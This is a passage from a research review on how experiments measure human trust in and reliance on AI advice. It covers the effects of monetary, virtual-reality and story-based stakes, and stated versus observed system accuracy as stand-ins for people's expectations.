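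Kaur and colleagues paid participants a flat £9 an hour in a study of how people value a system's decisions about hate speech. They considered penalties, because mistakes about hate speech can do serious harm, but rejected them because the study wasn't trying to encourage accuracy. Instead, they proposed a small bonus for passing comprehension checks. A trip-planning study paid £8 an hour plus £0.20 for each correct answer. Its researchers could have paid participants specifically for being right when the AI was wrong, but that bonus would have encouraged the appropriate reliance they wanted to measure. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) suggests that this concern is justified, since its participants relied on AI advice much less on decisions that carried a bonus.

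Kaur and colleagues are cautious about penalties, which may make the stakes feel higher but can put people off taking part, and they oppose any that are punitive. The framework is mainly a list of good questions, and no one has yet tested whether studies that use it produce better results. It does not say how large a bonus or penalty should be, but the payoff calculation can help with this, at least when a pilot study gives rough values for accuracy and for how much time or effort checking takes.

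### Can lost points stand in for risk?

Miller, who also co-wrote Jacovi and colleagues' paper, lists what an experiment needs to measure trust. Participants must do a task with a measurable result, and they must know that they risk something by wrongly trusting or distrusting the system. To measure trust through behaviour as well as ratings, the researcher must let participants choose whether to rely on the system. In two of the designs Miller describes, they make this choice before seeing the system's answer, as some of Zhang and colleagues' participants did. To find out whether explanations improve trust, the researcher must also vary the system's quality, as in the test for warranted trust, because a good explanation should lower people's trust in a bad model.

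Miller thinks that small stakes can meet the requirement of risk. He concedes that missing a bonus is nothing like undergoing invasive surgery, but he cites an experiment in which bonuses raised people's output on both a simple and a creative task, and another in which stakes of $1 changed how anonymous crowdworkers played economic games. He argues that if people change their behaviour for such sums, they have something at risk, so their reliance on a system can reveal trust.

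Miller makes the same case for game points, which he considers a reasonable substitute for low-stakes risk. His evidence is an anecdote about one of his laboratory's experiments, in which some participants made a leaderboard of their scores and others then asked to repeat the experiment without pay so that they could climb it. The points clearly mattered to these people, but partly because others could see them. A crowdworker alone at home, whose score disappears when she closes the window, may care less about points. The anecdote is therefore better evidence for points that participants can compare than for points in general.

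Vereschak and colleagues point out that participants know researchers are not allowed to hurt them. This objection applies to every method described here, but it is strongest against imagined harm. A participant in a driving simulator knows that she will be unhurt whatever the system does, and the participants who found a simulated evacuation hardly credible presumably knew they were safe too. One possible reply is that people can feel afraid without believing they are in danger, as they do at the cinema. Vereschak and colleagues cite research in experimental economics which suggests that a sufficiently immersive virtual environment may make people forget they are in an experiment and take risks more realistically.

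The objection is weaker against experiments that use money or points, because participants can regret a lost bonus or a low score without believing in a fictional danger. Here the ethical rules limit only how much participants can lose. A participant who knows that her base pay is safe also knows that, at worst, she will earn slightly less for half an hour's work. Miller accepts this limit and warns against concluding from low-stakes experiments that people would trust a system with serious decisions.

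He also mentions that experimenters could get around this by deceiving participants into thinking they are at risk. This could frighten participants without endangering them, but the ethical problems are obvious, and people who have been tricked may not believe the next experimenter.

Miller's argument therefore seems right for small risks, provided that participants care about what they can lose. Experimenters can test whether they care by making them give up something else to protect it. In the drone game, a participant who repeatedly spends 15 seconds to avoid losing 5 health points shows that the points are worth some of her time. If she never spends the time, even when the drone reports a high chance of a gunman, the risk of losing the points probably doesn't make her vulnerable.

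## Do higher stakes change trust or the use of advice?

If participants care about what they can lose, raising the stakes might change the trust they report, how often they ask for advice, or how often they follow it. These need not change together. Mayer and colleagues hold that people compare their trust with the risk they perceive. If so, a larger possible loss can stop someone from relying on another party without lowering her opinion of that party. Solberg and colleagues (2022), in *A Conceptual Model of Trust, Perceived Risk, and Reliance on AI Decision Aids*, adapted this model to AI systems at work and added other influences, such as how much control a person thinks she has over the system.

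### Earlier experiments

Ashoori and Weisz (2019), in *In AI We Trust?*, asked 320 crowdworkers to read about two decisions involving AI, one about a customer's meal plan and one about the length of a convicted person's prison sentence. The descriptions also varied in six other ways, such as whether the AI system made the decision or only advised a person. Participants rated how stressful a bad outcome would be for the person affected, averaging 3.7 out of 7 for the meal plan and 6.3 for the prison sentence. They rated the decision process as less trustworthy when the stakes were higher.

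But a prison sentence differs from a meal plan in more than its stakes. People may think that punishment calls for human judgement, or have heard that sentencing software can be biased. The participants also had nothing to lose, because they neither made these decisions nor were affected by them. Their answers are therefore closer to perceived trustworthiness than to trust. The participants also had no advice to request or follow.

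Other researchers made participants bear the stakes. Sato and colleagues (2020) told some participants that they would have to repeat the experiment if they did badly. This threat had no overall effect on their reported trust in an automated system, although it raised trust slightly when the workload was heavy. Chancey and colleagues (2017) used a similar threat, an unpaid extension of the session. Trust helped explain why participants followed the system's advice, but only when they faced the threat. If that holds generally, experiments without stakes will underestimate how much trust affects reliance.

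Hoesterey and Onnasch wanted participants to feel physically at risk, so they built a virtual-reality testbed in which a mistake can lead to a fall. In one experiment, 65 participants played an operator on another planet who had to walk along a ramp to restart frozen equipment. First they had to work out whether the atmosphere would damage the ramp and, if so, apply the right protective coating. If they got this wrong, the ramp began to crack, and participants who didn't turn back in time fell for a second and a half. Everyone did the task at both half a metre and 70 metres above the ground.

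An automated aid helped participants diagnose the atmosphere. It gave 34 of them a full diagnosis and the recipe for the coating, but only narrowed down the possibilities for the other 31. The aid was always right, but participants did not know this and were asked to verify its diagnosis by checking instrument readings. The fewer of the necessary readings they checked, the more they relied on the aid.

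Participants felt much more at risk at 70 metres. Height accounted for about half of the variation in their risk ratings once other factors were set aside (partial eta squared = 0.51). They reported the same trust in the aid at both heights, but they checked more readings at 70 metres (partial eta squared = 0.10). Nearly all of this increase came from the group with the full diagnosis, since the other group had to check readings anyway to finish the task.

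This is good evidence that stakes can change reliance without changing reported trust, because the task and the aid were the same at both heights. It also fits the payoff calculation for checking, in which a more serious mistake makes checking more worthwhile even if a person's opinion of the system stays the same. However, the aid never made a mistake, so participants had little reason to trust it less. Their sense of risk also faded during the session, and they could take off the headset at any time.

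Fictional dangers have produced less consistent results. Perkins and colleagues (2010) found that participants relied less on a route planner when the story included hazards on the road. Lyons and Stokes (2012) found that participants relied more on an automated tool than on a human adviser when an attack on their route was more likely. However, participants may have turned to the tool because the human's advice looked bad. He gave no reasons, and in the high-risk version his route contradicted the record of past attacks.

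### Ten cents for every answer

Marcoccia and colleagues ran the largest recent experiments on stakes and AI advice, with 3,132 participants across five studies. They asked about film details rarely mentioned online, so the language model that gave the advice, Step 3.5 Flash, tended to make up an answer and was almost always wrong.

The researchers wanted wrong advice because following good advice is sensible, which makes it hard to tell whether someone relies on it too much. Participants who followed the advice nearly always got the answer wrong, though their decision to follow it may still have been reasonable. When the researchers put the same questions to three stronger models, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, the models answered many of them correctly, so someone used to such models could reasonably have expected better advice.

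In the first two studies, with 314 and 310 participants, the answers had no consequences. Participants without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions in one study and 44% in the other, while those who could consult the AI system declined 6% and 3%.

The other three studies added stakes. The researchers randomly assigned participants to work with or without AI, and with or without 10 cents to win or lose on each answer. In Study 2 (812 participants), they explained the payment rule once, at the start, and asked participants how confident they were after each answer. In Study 3 (843 participants), they stopped asking about confidence and repeated the payment rule with every question. Study 4 (853 participants) was the same as Study 3, except that the AI system's answer appeared automatically.

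| Outcome | No AI, no stakes | No AI, stakes | AI, no stakes | AI, stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declined to answer, Study 2 | 17% | 21% | 1% | 2% |
| Declined to answer, Study 3 | 32% | 41% | 2% | 8% |
| Declined to answer, Study 4 | 35% | 39% | 1% | 7% |
| Answered correctly, Study 2 | 28% | 33% | 10% | 17% |
| Answered correctly, Study 3 | 28% | 27% | 11% | 16% |
| Answered correctly, Study 4 | 27% | 27% | 7% | 14% |
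| Requests for advice (out of 6), Study 2 | – | – | 5.44 | 4.93 |
| Requests for advice (out of 6), Study 3 | – | – | 5.27 | 4.53 |
| Self-confidence (0–100), Study 2 | 29.6 | 37.7 | 75.9 | 73.5 |

Putting money at risk made participants ask for advice less often. They made 9% fewer requests in Study 2 and 14% fewer in Study 3, but still asked for advice on at least three quarters of the questions.

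Stakes seem to have reduced reliance too, but the researchers did not directly report how often participants followed the advice. Study 4 gives an upper limit, because everyone in the AI groups saw the advice. Following wrong advice produces a wrong answer, so participants can't have followed it more often than they answered wrongly. Wrong answers fell from about 92% of questions without stakes to 79% with them. In Studies 3 and 4, participants without AI did not become more accurate when money was at stake, so the improvement with AI probably came more from rejecting bad advice than from trying harder to remember the films. Study 2 is less clear, because stakes improved accuracy both with and without AI.

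The researchers preregistered a prediction that higher stakes would make people decline to answer more often, but that this increase would be smaller when AI advice was available. The difference between the increase with AI and the increase without it was about −3 percentage points in Study 2, −3 in Study 3 and +1 in Study 4. None of these differences was statistically significant, so the prediction failed in all three studies. However, each estimate has a margin of error of 7 or 8 points, so the studies can't rule out a modest effect of the kind the researchers predicted.

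Percentage points may also be a poor way to compare the groups, because participants with AI hardly ever declined to begin with. In Study 3, higher stakes quadrupled their rate of declining, from 2% to 8%. Without AI, the rate rose by just over a quarter, from 32% to 41%. Proportionally, stakes had a larger effect with AI, the opposite of the prediction.

The gap between the groups nevertheless remained wide with stakes. Based on the Study 3 averages, a participant with AI and stakes would have lost about 36 cents on paper over the six questions, while one without AI would have lost about 3 cents. Either would have lost nothing by declining every question.

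Stakes raised self-confidence by 8 points among participants without AI, but made no clear difference among those with AI, who were already very confident in answers that were mostly wrong. Participants without AI or stakes declined only 17% of questions in Study 2, compared with 32% to 44% in the other studies. The researchers suggest that asking about confidence may have encouraged guessing.

None of the five studies measured trust. Marcoccia and colleagues mention trust as one possible reason why people with AI rarely decline to answer. Other possible reasons are that having an answer to hand makes it seem easier to commit to one, or that fluent text suppresses the doubt that would otherwise make people pause. Participants asked for less advice when the stakes were higher, but this may be because they trusted it less or because the risk of losing money made them want to think for themselves.

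### Payment combined with feedback

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, mixed correct and incorrect advice to test whether participants became more selective. Participants solved puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which the answer that first comes to mind is usually wrong. They could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly instructed to answer some puzzles correctly and others incorrectly.

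In the experiment on incentives, 238 of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned straight away whether they had been right. The other 212 received neither bonuses nor feedback. When participants consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, those with incentives and feedback rejected its answer 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for the others. They also followed it slightly more often when it was right (92.2% against 87.6%). Their reliance was therefore more appropriate, though they still accepted more than half of the wrong answers.

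Shaw and Nave did not include a group with payment but no feedback, so their results can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback. A participant who is told that she got a puzzle wrong after copying the chatbot's answer learns that it makes mistakes, and this changes her expectations as well as her motivation.

Everyone also had to do one puzzle without the chatbot. Of the participants with incentives and feedback, 64.2% got it right, compared with 42.4% of the others. If they were thinking harder throughout, they may have rejected wrong advice because they had worked out the right answer themselves, which they could do without any change in how much they trusted the chatbot.

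Shaw and Nave asked participants how much they trusted AI, and those who reported more trust were more likely to follow the chatbot. They used these answers to explain differences between people, but did not test whether incentives changed trust.

### Stakes in a story

In two papers from September 2026, people judged advice in imagined situations. For *Trustworthy FinAInce*, Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026) wrote eight stories about personal finance, on subjects such as travel insurance, credit card debt and graduate school. In half of them, the decision had larger or longer-lasting financial consequences. Each of 285 American adults read four stories, each with advice, and rated whether they would trust the advice in the character's place and whether they would feel comfortable following it.

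High stakes increased participants' worry that the advice was harmful or misleading by 0.44 standard deviations. They reduced trust and intended reliance much less, by 0.11 and 0.16 standard deviations. The effect on trust disappeared once the researchers controlled for participants' other ratings of the advice, including its safety and overall quality. This is consistent with higher stakes lowering trust by making people think about harm. However, participants gave all their ratings together, so the order in which they formed these judgements is unknown.

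The study compares four high-stakes stories with four low-stakes ones on different subjects, so some of the difference may come from the subjects rather than the stakes. The results also combine advice written in the style of an AI system, a financial planner and an online forum. The small fall in trust may therefore apply to financial advice in general. Participants received $3 whatever they answered, and nobody had to act on the advice.

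Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) compared medicine with academic advising, where they considered the stakes to be lower. In the medical half, 166 participants imagined being a patient and watched a video of a technician scanning a leg for blood clots. The technician worked without AI, asked an AI system to check the scan, or had an AI system monitor him throughout. In some videos he made two mistakes and then corrected them. The researchers combined these results with data from 157 participants in their earlier study of academic advising.

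The human expert's mistakes lowered participants' trust in the expert from an average of 79 to 68 out of 100 across the two settings. The researchers found no evidence that the fall was larger in one setting than in the other. The mistakes had little effect on trust in the AI system, which was never wrong.

One result, the rating of expertise, did differ between the settings. In medicine, participants rated the technician's expertise 5.7 out of 7 when an AI system monitored him and 4.6 when he worked without AI. In advising, the corresponding ratings were 5.7 and 5.9. The effect size for this difference between the settings was fairly small (partial eta squared = 0.039).

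Kim, Daneshi and colleagues warn against attributing the difference to stakes, because people expect different things from medical technicians and academic advisers. The format also changed, from an interactive advising session to a short video. Participants played the role of decision subjects, so they watched someone else use the AI system and had no advice to seek or follow themselves.

Information about risk had no clear effect on trust in a study of automated driving, *The Mediating Effects of Emotions on Trust* (Avetisyan, Abolarin and colleagues, 2025). The 70 participants first saw a video about the dangers of self-driving cars, a video about their safety benefits, or nothing about risk. They then watched recordings of a car driving with and without errors. The errors did predict how much participants trusted the car.

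The video about dangers put the accident rate of self-driving cars at 9.1 per million miles, compared with 4.1 for human drivers. These figures concern how likely a car is to fail, so they relate to positive expectations. Raising the stakes would mean making the consequences of a failure worse, but the participants were watching from a desk, where no failure could have consequences for them.

### Why the results differ

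The table shows which outcomes each main study recorded and how they changed. A dash means the study did not report an effect of stakes on that outcome.

| Study | Higher stakes | Participants | Reported trust | Advice-seeking | Reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ashoori and Weisz | Described | 320 | Lower | – | – |
| Hoesterey and Onnasch's testbed | Simulated fall | 65 | No change | – | More checking |
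| Marcoccia and colleagues, Studies 2–4 | 10 cents won or lost | 2,508 | – | Lower | Probably lower |
| Shaw and Nave, Study 3 | 20-cent bonus, lottery and feedback | 450 | – | – | More selective |
| Kapadia and colleagues | Described | 285 | Slightly lower | – | Slightly lower (intended) |

Trust was lower in two of these studies when participants were told the stakes were higher, but the simulated fall did not change it. These results may be compatible because participants answered different questions. Kapadia and colleagues asked whether they would trust the advice in the character's situation. The more the character has to lose, the better the advice has to be to merit trust. In the virtual-reality experiment, participants rated the automated aid itself, which worked equally well at both heights. Similarly, a loan officer could call a system trustworthy but say she would not trust it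 with a million-pound loan.

When the stakes change, the subject of the decision often changes too, as it did from meals to prison. Experimenters can avoid this by keeping the task the same and changing only the size of the loss, as with the height of the ramp or the money for film questions. Researchers who use stories could write two versions of each, for instance with the same couple choosing the same type of mortgage but borrowing different amounts.

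Payments may also be too small to have much effect. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that theirs were modest and that larger sums might have made participants more cautious. Even largerlyer payments may have little effect if participants forget about them. Stakes made people without AI decline significantly more often in Study 3, which reminded them of the payments with every question, but not in Study 2, which explained the payments only once. The confidence question also differed between the studies, so the reminders may not fully explain the different results. Comparing 10 cents, $1 and $10 in one experiment would show more clearly whether the size of the payment matters.

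Higher stakes can make people work harder, which may change how much they rely on advice without changing how much they trust it. Researchers can check for this by including a group without AI. If higher stakes improve that group's accuracy, as in Shaw and Nave's experiment, effort probably explains part of the change in reliance. If the group's accuracy doesn't improve, effort is a less likely explanation, although participants who receive advice might still examine it more carefully.

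### From stakes to vulnerability

In experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues, participants behaved differently when 10 cents depended on each answer. This supports Miller's view that small sums can give people something to lose, but it doesn't show that participants' trust in the AI system changed.

If behaviour stays the same, vulnerability is harder to judge, because participants may have cared about the loss and still thought it best to follow the advice. Ratings of how much risk they felt, like those in the virtual-reality experiment, can help separate these participants from those who felt they had nothing to lose.

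None of the studies in the table reported how stakes affect trust, advice-seeking and reliance together. An experiment could do this by using the same task at two levels of stakes, and it could also test whether experimenters need stakes at all. Participants would rate their trust before and after learning what they could lose, then decide whether to request and follow advice. If the first rating predicted their behaviour as well as the second, researchers could measure trust without the expense of real stakes. Chancey and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt that the first rating would predict behaviour as well, since trust helped to explain their participants' behaviour only when performing badly could mean spending time unpaid.

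## How do experiments set expectations, and can accuracy stand in for them?

Stakes give participants something to lose, but trust also requires them to expect that the advice will help. Experimenters usually try to create this expectation through the AI's accuracy. They state it, make the first recommendations correct, or keep accuracy above a minimum. Because accuracy is easy to set, some researchers treat it as if it were the expectation.

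### Three ways to create positive expectations

The quickest way to set expectations is to tell participants something good about the system. An experimenter might say that it is right 90% of the time, or only that it is "reliable" or has done this kind of work before. A percentage gives everyone the same information, whereas "reliable" may mean 99% correct to one participant and 75% to another. Even with a percentage, a participant may wonder whether it applies to difficult cases like the one in front of her.

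Experimenters can also let participants form a good opinion of the AI for themselves by making its first recommendation, or first few, correct. Vereschak and colleagues cite research suggesting that the damage from an early mistake is unlikely to fade. They add that a mistake near the end can distort ratings too, because of a memory bias.

A perfect start, such as five correct recommendations in a row, is fairly strong evidence that a system is accurate. A system that is right 70% of the time has a 17% chance of getting its first five recommendations right (0.7⁵), while one that is right 90% of the time has a 59% chance. A participant who began by thinking these two accuracy rates equally likely should, after seeing five correct recommendations, consider 90% about three and a half times as likely as 70%. So an experimenter who states an accuracy of 70% and also scripts a perfect start gives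 participants conflicting information.

The remaining method is to keep accuracy above a minimum throughout. This works only if participants can tell when the advice is right, and their expectations may take time to form. Yu, Conway and colleagues found in *User Trust Dynamics* (2017) that mistakes affect trust more than successes do. Two systems that each get 16 out of 20 recommendations right may therefore leave participants with different expectations if one makes its mistakes early and the other late.

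### Is 60 to 70% accuracy the minimum for trust?

Vereschak and colleagues write that previous studies indicate a threshold of 60% to 70% accuracy for investigating trust in a decision-support system. Below it, they write, a study is more likely to be about distrust. They cite three papers: Zhang and colleagues' income-prediction experiment; Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach's *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (2019); and Yu, Taib and colleagues' *Trust and Reliance Based on System Accuracy* (2016).

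Yin and colleagues asked whether accuracy affects trust, not how much accuracy trust requires. One of their models was right only 55% of the time. The 70% figure fits the work of Yu's team better. Their participants looked for faulty items on a fictional production line with the help of an automated system, and learned its accuracy from feedback. In a later paper, *Do I Trust My Machine Teammate?*, Yu, Berkovsky and colleagues (2019) suggested that 70% accuracy was the threshold between increasing and decreasing trust. In a 2018 chapter, Yu, Berkovsky and colleagues were more cautious, describing a "possible threshold" for accepting the system and notable differences between two groups of users.

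The level of accuracy at which trust stops falling and starts rising probably depends on what people expected beforehand. Someone who expects a system to be right 70% of the time will think better of it after seeing 80% and worse after seeing 60%. Someone who expects 95% may lose some trust at 90% but still trust the system a great deal. The 70% figure may therefore reflect what participants expected of one simulated factory system, rather than the lowest accuracy at which people can trust a system.

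*Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (2007) sets a threshold of about 75% reliability for automation that diagnoses problems, below which people may keep depending on it even when they would do better to ignore it. Dependence is not the same as trust, but such continued dependence makes it hard to believe that people stop expecting anything useful from a system once its accuracy falls below 70%.

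No single minimum accuracy could suit every task. Vereschak and colleagues expect the threshold to vary with context, and think 80% would be too low in medicine. It must also vary with the number of possible answers. Guessing is right half the time on a yes-or-no question, so 60% is a poor result, but a program that picked the right diagnosis from a hundred options 60% of the time might be very useful. High accuracy can also be misleading when the event is rare. If one patient in a hundred has a disease, a program that declares everyone healthy is 99% accurate but never finds a case.

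The payoff calculation for stakes also shows that there is no single minimum accuracy at which advice is worth following. If a participant can abstain, the minimum is 50% when a mistake costs as much as a correct decision earns, but 90% when it costs nine times as much. If the participant can decide alone instead, the minimum depends on how often she would be right without the advice.

People can have positive expectations of a system whose accuracy is far below any of these thresholds if they don't know how inaccurate it is. Marcoccia and colleagues' language model was almost always wrong about film details, but participants still asked for its advice on at least three quarters of the questions. Accuracy above 70% is neither necessary for positive expectations nor enough to guarantee them.

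### Stated and observed accuracy

Yin and colleagues ran the founding experiments on stated and observed accuracy. Stated accuracy is the share of correct advice that participants are told to expect, and observed accuracy is the share they see during the study. Crowdworkers predicted the outcomes of 40 real speed dates. For each date, they read about the two people, including how one had rated the other on traits such as attractiveness and intelligence. They predicted whether the rater would want a second date, saw a model's prediction, and could then change their answer. After 20 dates, a feedback screen showed participants their own accuracy so far and the model's.

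In the first experiment, some participants read that the model had been right 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of the time on earlier data, and others received no figure. Everyone saw the same predictions, 80% of which were correct in the first half. The stated accuracies were true because the researchers had built four models that achieved them on a separate set of 500 daters but made identical predictions for the 40 dates in the experiment.

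The researchers measured reliance by how often participants' final answers agreed with the model's, and by how often participants who first disagreed with the model switched to its answer. At the end, participants rated, from 1 to 10, how much they had trusted the model before and after the feedback.

Stated accuracy accounted for 6.1% of the variation in switching and 4.9% in trust ratings before the feedback, and for 1.4% and 0.8% afterwards. In the first half, participants told that the model was 90% or 95% accurate followed it more often than the rest, while those told 60% or 70% followed it about as often as those given no figure. Paying some participants 10 cents for each correct answer had no detectable effect on reliance or trust. The payoff calculation predicts no effect on reliance when people can only accept or reject advice.

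Two further experiments varied the observed accuracy.

| Experiment | Participants | Stated accuracy | Observed accuracy before feedback | Effects after feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,994 | None, 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% | 80% | Stated accuracy still mattered, but less |
| 2 | 757 | 60% or 90% | 55% or 100% | Stated accuracy mattered at 100%, with no clear effect at 55% |
| 3 | 1,042 | 50% or 90% | 55%, 80% or 100% | Both stated and observed accuracy mattered |

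In the third experiment, stated accuracy still mattered when participants had seen the model get only 55% right. Yin and colleagues suspect that this result differed from the second experiment's because the stated accuracy figures were further apart in the third.

Participants who saw 80% accuracy could reasonably keep some faith in the stated 90%. Over 20 dates, a model that is right 90% of the time would get 16 or fewer right about 13% of the time by chance. It would get 11 or fewer right less than 0.01% of the time, so participants who saw 55% had good reason to stop believing the stated figure.

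Yin and colleagues also explored how participants changed their minds. The data best fitted the idea that people compare the model's observed accuracy with their own and trust the model more if its accuracy is higher, unless it falls far short of the stated accuracy. This is another reason to doubt that there is a universal minimum accuracy, since the same model will be more accurate than only some of the participants.

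Participants gave both trust ratings at the end, so those who had just learned that the model did badly may have remembered trusting it less than they had. Reliance showed a similar pattern, and measuring it didn't depend on memory. But even before feedback, stated accuracy explained only about a twentieth of the variation in trust ratings or reliance, so an experimenter could infer little about a participant's trust from the stated accuracy alone.

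Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, studied stated accuracy and observed accuracy together with the model's confidence in its predictions. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, conclude from controlled studies that observed accuracy often influences trust and reliance more than either stated accuracy or the model's confidence does.

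People may also give good advice too little weight because they overestimate their own judgement. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) found that participants in an online fact-checking experiment responded too little to AI predictions, and attributed this largely to excessive self-confidence. An overconfident participant could fully believe a stated accuracy of 90% and still ignore the advice because she thinks she is right 95% of the time.

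People can also overvalue an algorithm's advice. In two stock-forecasting experiments in *Overvaluing Algorithmic Advice* (Hanaki, Mao and colleagues, 2026), participants offered more money for advice from an algorithm than for advice from financial experts or other participants, although the algorithm's advice was no more accurate.

### When advice is not what people expected

Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, came closer to measuring expectations directly. They asked 218 people to assess six applicants for a job as an insurance and finance clerk, using each applicant's CV and a suitability score from an algorithm. Three of the scores were accurate, judged by ratings the researchers had collected from six graduate students, and the other three were 40% too low. After giving their own score, participants rated their trust in the algorithm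 and said whether it had "returned a value that I expected".

Inaccurate scores surprised participants more, raising the average violation of expectations from 2.7 to 3.4 on a five-point scale, and trust fell from 3.0 to 2.5. The researchers estimated that violated expectations accounted for all of accuracy's effect on trust but less than half of its effect on behaviour. Participants' own scores were 12.3 points further from the algorithm's when the algorithm was inaccurate, and violated expectations explained 5.3 of those points. Hunsicker and colleagues suggest that seeing the algorithm's score also pulled participants' own scores towards it, whatever they had expected.

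These results fit the theory that trust depends on expectations, but they don't establish it. Participants reported surprise and trust together after each applicant, so either could have influenced the other. Hunsicker and colleagues originally planned to test perceived competence as the link between accuracy and trust, but replaced it with expectations while writing the paper.

The question about expected values also doesn't distinguish positive expectations from predictions, since a participant who thinks the algorithm underrates everybody will say she expected its low scores. Hunsicker and colleagues acknowledge that they did not ask what participants thought of the system beforehand.

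Participants' opinions of the algorithm's accuracy also differed much less than its actual accuracy. When asked whether its outputs were accurate, they gave an average of 2.7 out of 5 after seeing the accurate scores and 2.5 after seeing the inaccurate ones.

### Trust ratings and accuracy estimates

If participants' trust and their beliefs about accuracy always moved together, researchers could measure just one of them. An experiment by Ventura and colleagues seems to support the idea that they do. The researchers recruited 418 people in the UK to judge an AI system that classified pictures of skin lesions. Each participant saw 15 cases with the system's melanoma score, a reliability score and a map of the areas that had influenced the prediction. For each case, participants used sliders from 0 to 100 to rate their trust in the prediction, its trustworthiness and its likely accuracy.

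Ratings of trust, trustworthiness and estimated accuracy were almost interchangeable. Trust correlated at 0.93 with trustworthiness and 0.87 with estimated accuracy, and trustworthiness correlated at 0.91 with estimated accuracy. Average ratings were 70 for both trust and trustworthiness and 72 for estimated accuracy. Ventura and colleagues conclude that people may not reliably distinguish the three concepts without guidance.

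The design probably made the ratings more alike. Participants moved three similar sliders for the same prediction, and the only bonus, £1.50 for the top 10% of participants, rewarded them for estimating accuracy well. They also had nothing to lose if the system misjudged a lesion, so their trust ratings measured confidence at most, which would probably resemble a judgement of accuracy. A better test would give participants something to lose from a wrong prediction and check whether their ratings then differed more.

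Ventura and colleagues also tested what shapes expectations. In the introduction, some participants saw examples of confident predictions, some saw unconfident ones, and some learned that blurring or rotating a picture could change the result. The researchers also divided participants among five sets of cases that differed in how often the system was right. The set of cases explained about 31% of the variation in the gap between trust ratings and measures of the system's performance, while the introduction explained about 3%. Ventura and colleagues infer that participants noticed how good the predictions were.

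This inference is weaker than it looks, because the gap between trust and accuracy can change with the set of cases even if trust stays the same. If everyone gave a trust rating of 70 regardless of what they saw, the gap would be zero for a set of cases in which the system is right 70% of the time and 20 points for a set in which it is right 50% of the time. The set of cases would explain all the variation in the gap, although nobody had noticed a difference in accuracy. The raw trust ratings are a better guide, and the set of cases explained only 6.4% of their variation. Participants also did not see the correct diagnoses, so they had to guess the system's accuracy from the pictures and scores. Their trust did not become better calibrated over the 15 cases.

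### The case for accuracy as a proxy

Experimenters have good reasons to use accuracy in place of expectations. They can set accuracy exactly, which they can't do with a participant's expectations, and they can use it to roughly compare a study of loans with a study of speed dating. Correct advice also serves most goals people have when they consult a system, so a person who thinks the system is usually right will usually expect it to help her. Yin and colleagues' results support this, since changing accuracy alone changed both trust ratings and reliance.

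But an average doesn't show which mistakes a system makes. Suppose two systems each assess 1,000 loan applicants, of whom 800 would repay and 200 would default. The bank loses £1,000 in profit when it refuses an applicant who would repay and £10,000 when it lends to one who defaults. Loan officers follow all of the systems' advice.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Good applicants wrongly refused | 80 | 20 |
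| Defaulters wrongly approved | 20 | 80 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Cost of mistakes to the bank | £280,000 | £820,000 |
| Chance that a good applicant is refused | 10% | 2.5% |

An officer who wants to protect the bank has more reason to expect good results from System A. An applicant who would repay should prefer System B, which is a quarter as likely to refuse him. If an experimenter told them only that the system was "90% accurate", neither would learn how often it makes the error that matters most to them.

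The mistakes can also be concentrated in one group. If 100 of the good applicants are self-employed and account for all 80 of System A's wrongful refusals, the system rejects 80% of good self-employed applicants and no other good applicants, but its accuracy is still 90%.

Researchers can also describe these differences using recall and precision. Recall is the share of defaulters that a system identifies, and precision is the share of the people it identifies who would default. System A has a recall of 90% and a precision of 69%, while System B has a recall of 60% and a precision of 86%. Yin and colleagues describe research by Kay and colleagues in which people considered four hypothetical applications, such as electricity monitoring. When judging whether a system's performance was acceptable, people tended to give recall more weight than precision, but how much more depended on the application.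 So even when people care only about correctness, their expectations concern particular kinds of mistakes.

Accuracy often can't stand in for what people expect. Besides the privacy and fairness that Jacovi and colleagues' contracts can cover, a person may expect loyalty. For example, a website might predict very accurately which loans a customer could repay, but recommend whichever of them pays the website the highest commission. The customer could believe every prediction and still not trust the recommendation, because she expects an adviser to be on her side. Interviews may reveal such expectations, but more accurate predictions wouldn't meet them.

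The more basic problem is that accuracy is a property of the system, and people's expectations may not match it. Hanaki and colleagues' participants expected too much of an algorithm, and Hunsicker and colleagues' participants doubted accurate outputs. An experimenter can usefully vary accuracy, but she can't infer participants' beliefs from it. She could easily learn what they expect by asking them, before the task, how many of the next 20 recommendations they think will be right and which kind of mistake would worry them most. From their answers, she could tell whether her instructions had worked and whether two participants who read the same accuracy figure interpreted it the same way.

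### Writing mistakes into the advice

Experiments on whether people reject bad AI advice need the AI to make mistakes, and on many tasks leading models now make too few. If a model is wrong 2% of the time, a participant who makes 40 decisions will see 0.8 mistakes on average, and about 45% of participants will see none. Researchers have therefore begun to script mistakes, as Shaw and Nave did, or to use a weak model, as Marcoccia and colleagues did. Ventura and colleagues used a classifier that performed well on test data, but made sure that every set of 15 cases contained at least one missed melanoma and one false alarm.

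Such designs still allow fair comparisons between groups that see the same mistakes. In Hunsicker and colleagues' experiment, half of the participants also saw a chart explaining each score, and they stayed closer to the inaccurate scores than participants who saw no explanations. But scripted mistakes make it harder to say how often a real system would mislead people.

If a system is wrong a fraction e of the time and people follow a fraction f of its wrong advice, it misleads them in e × f of their decisions. If half the advice in an experiment is wrong and participants follow half of that wrong advice, it misleads them 25% of the time. With the same f, a real system that is wrong 2% of the time would mislead people 1% of the time. But f probably depends on e, because people who rarely see a mistake have less reason to look for one. If they followed 90% of the real system's wrong advice,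 it would mislead them 1.8% of the time, nearly twice the estimate based on the experiment's f.

Scripted mistakes may also be easier or harder to spot than real ones. Hunsicker and colleagues made theirs large and always in the same direction, and they note that real errors may be smaller and go either way. A strong model's remaining mistakes may be concentrated in cases that people also find difficult. If so, experiments with obvious mistakes will make people look more vigilant than they are.

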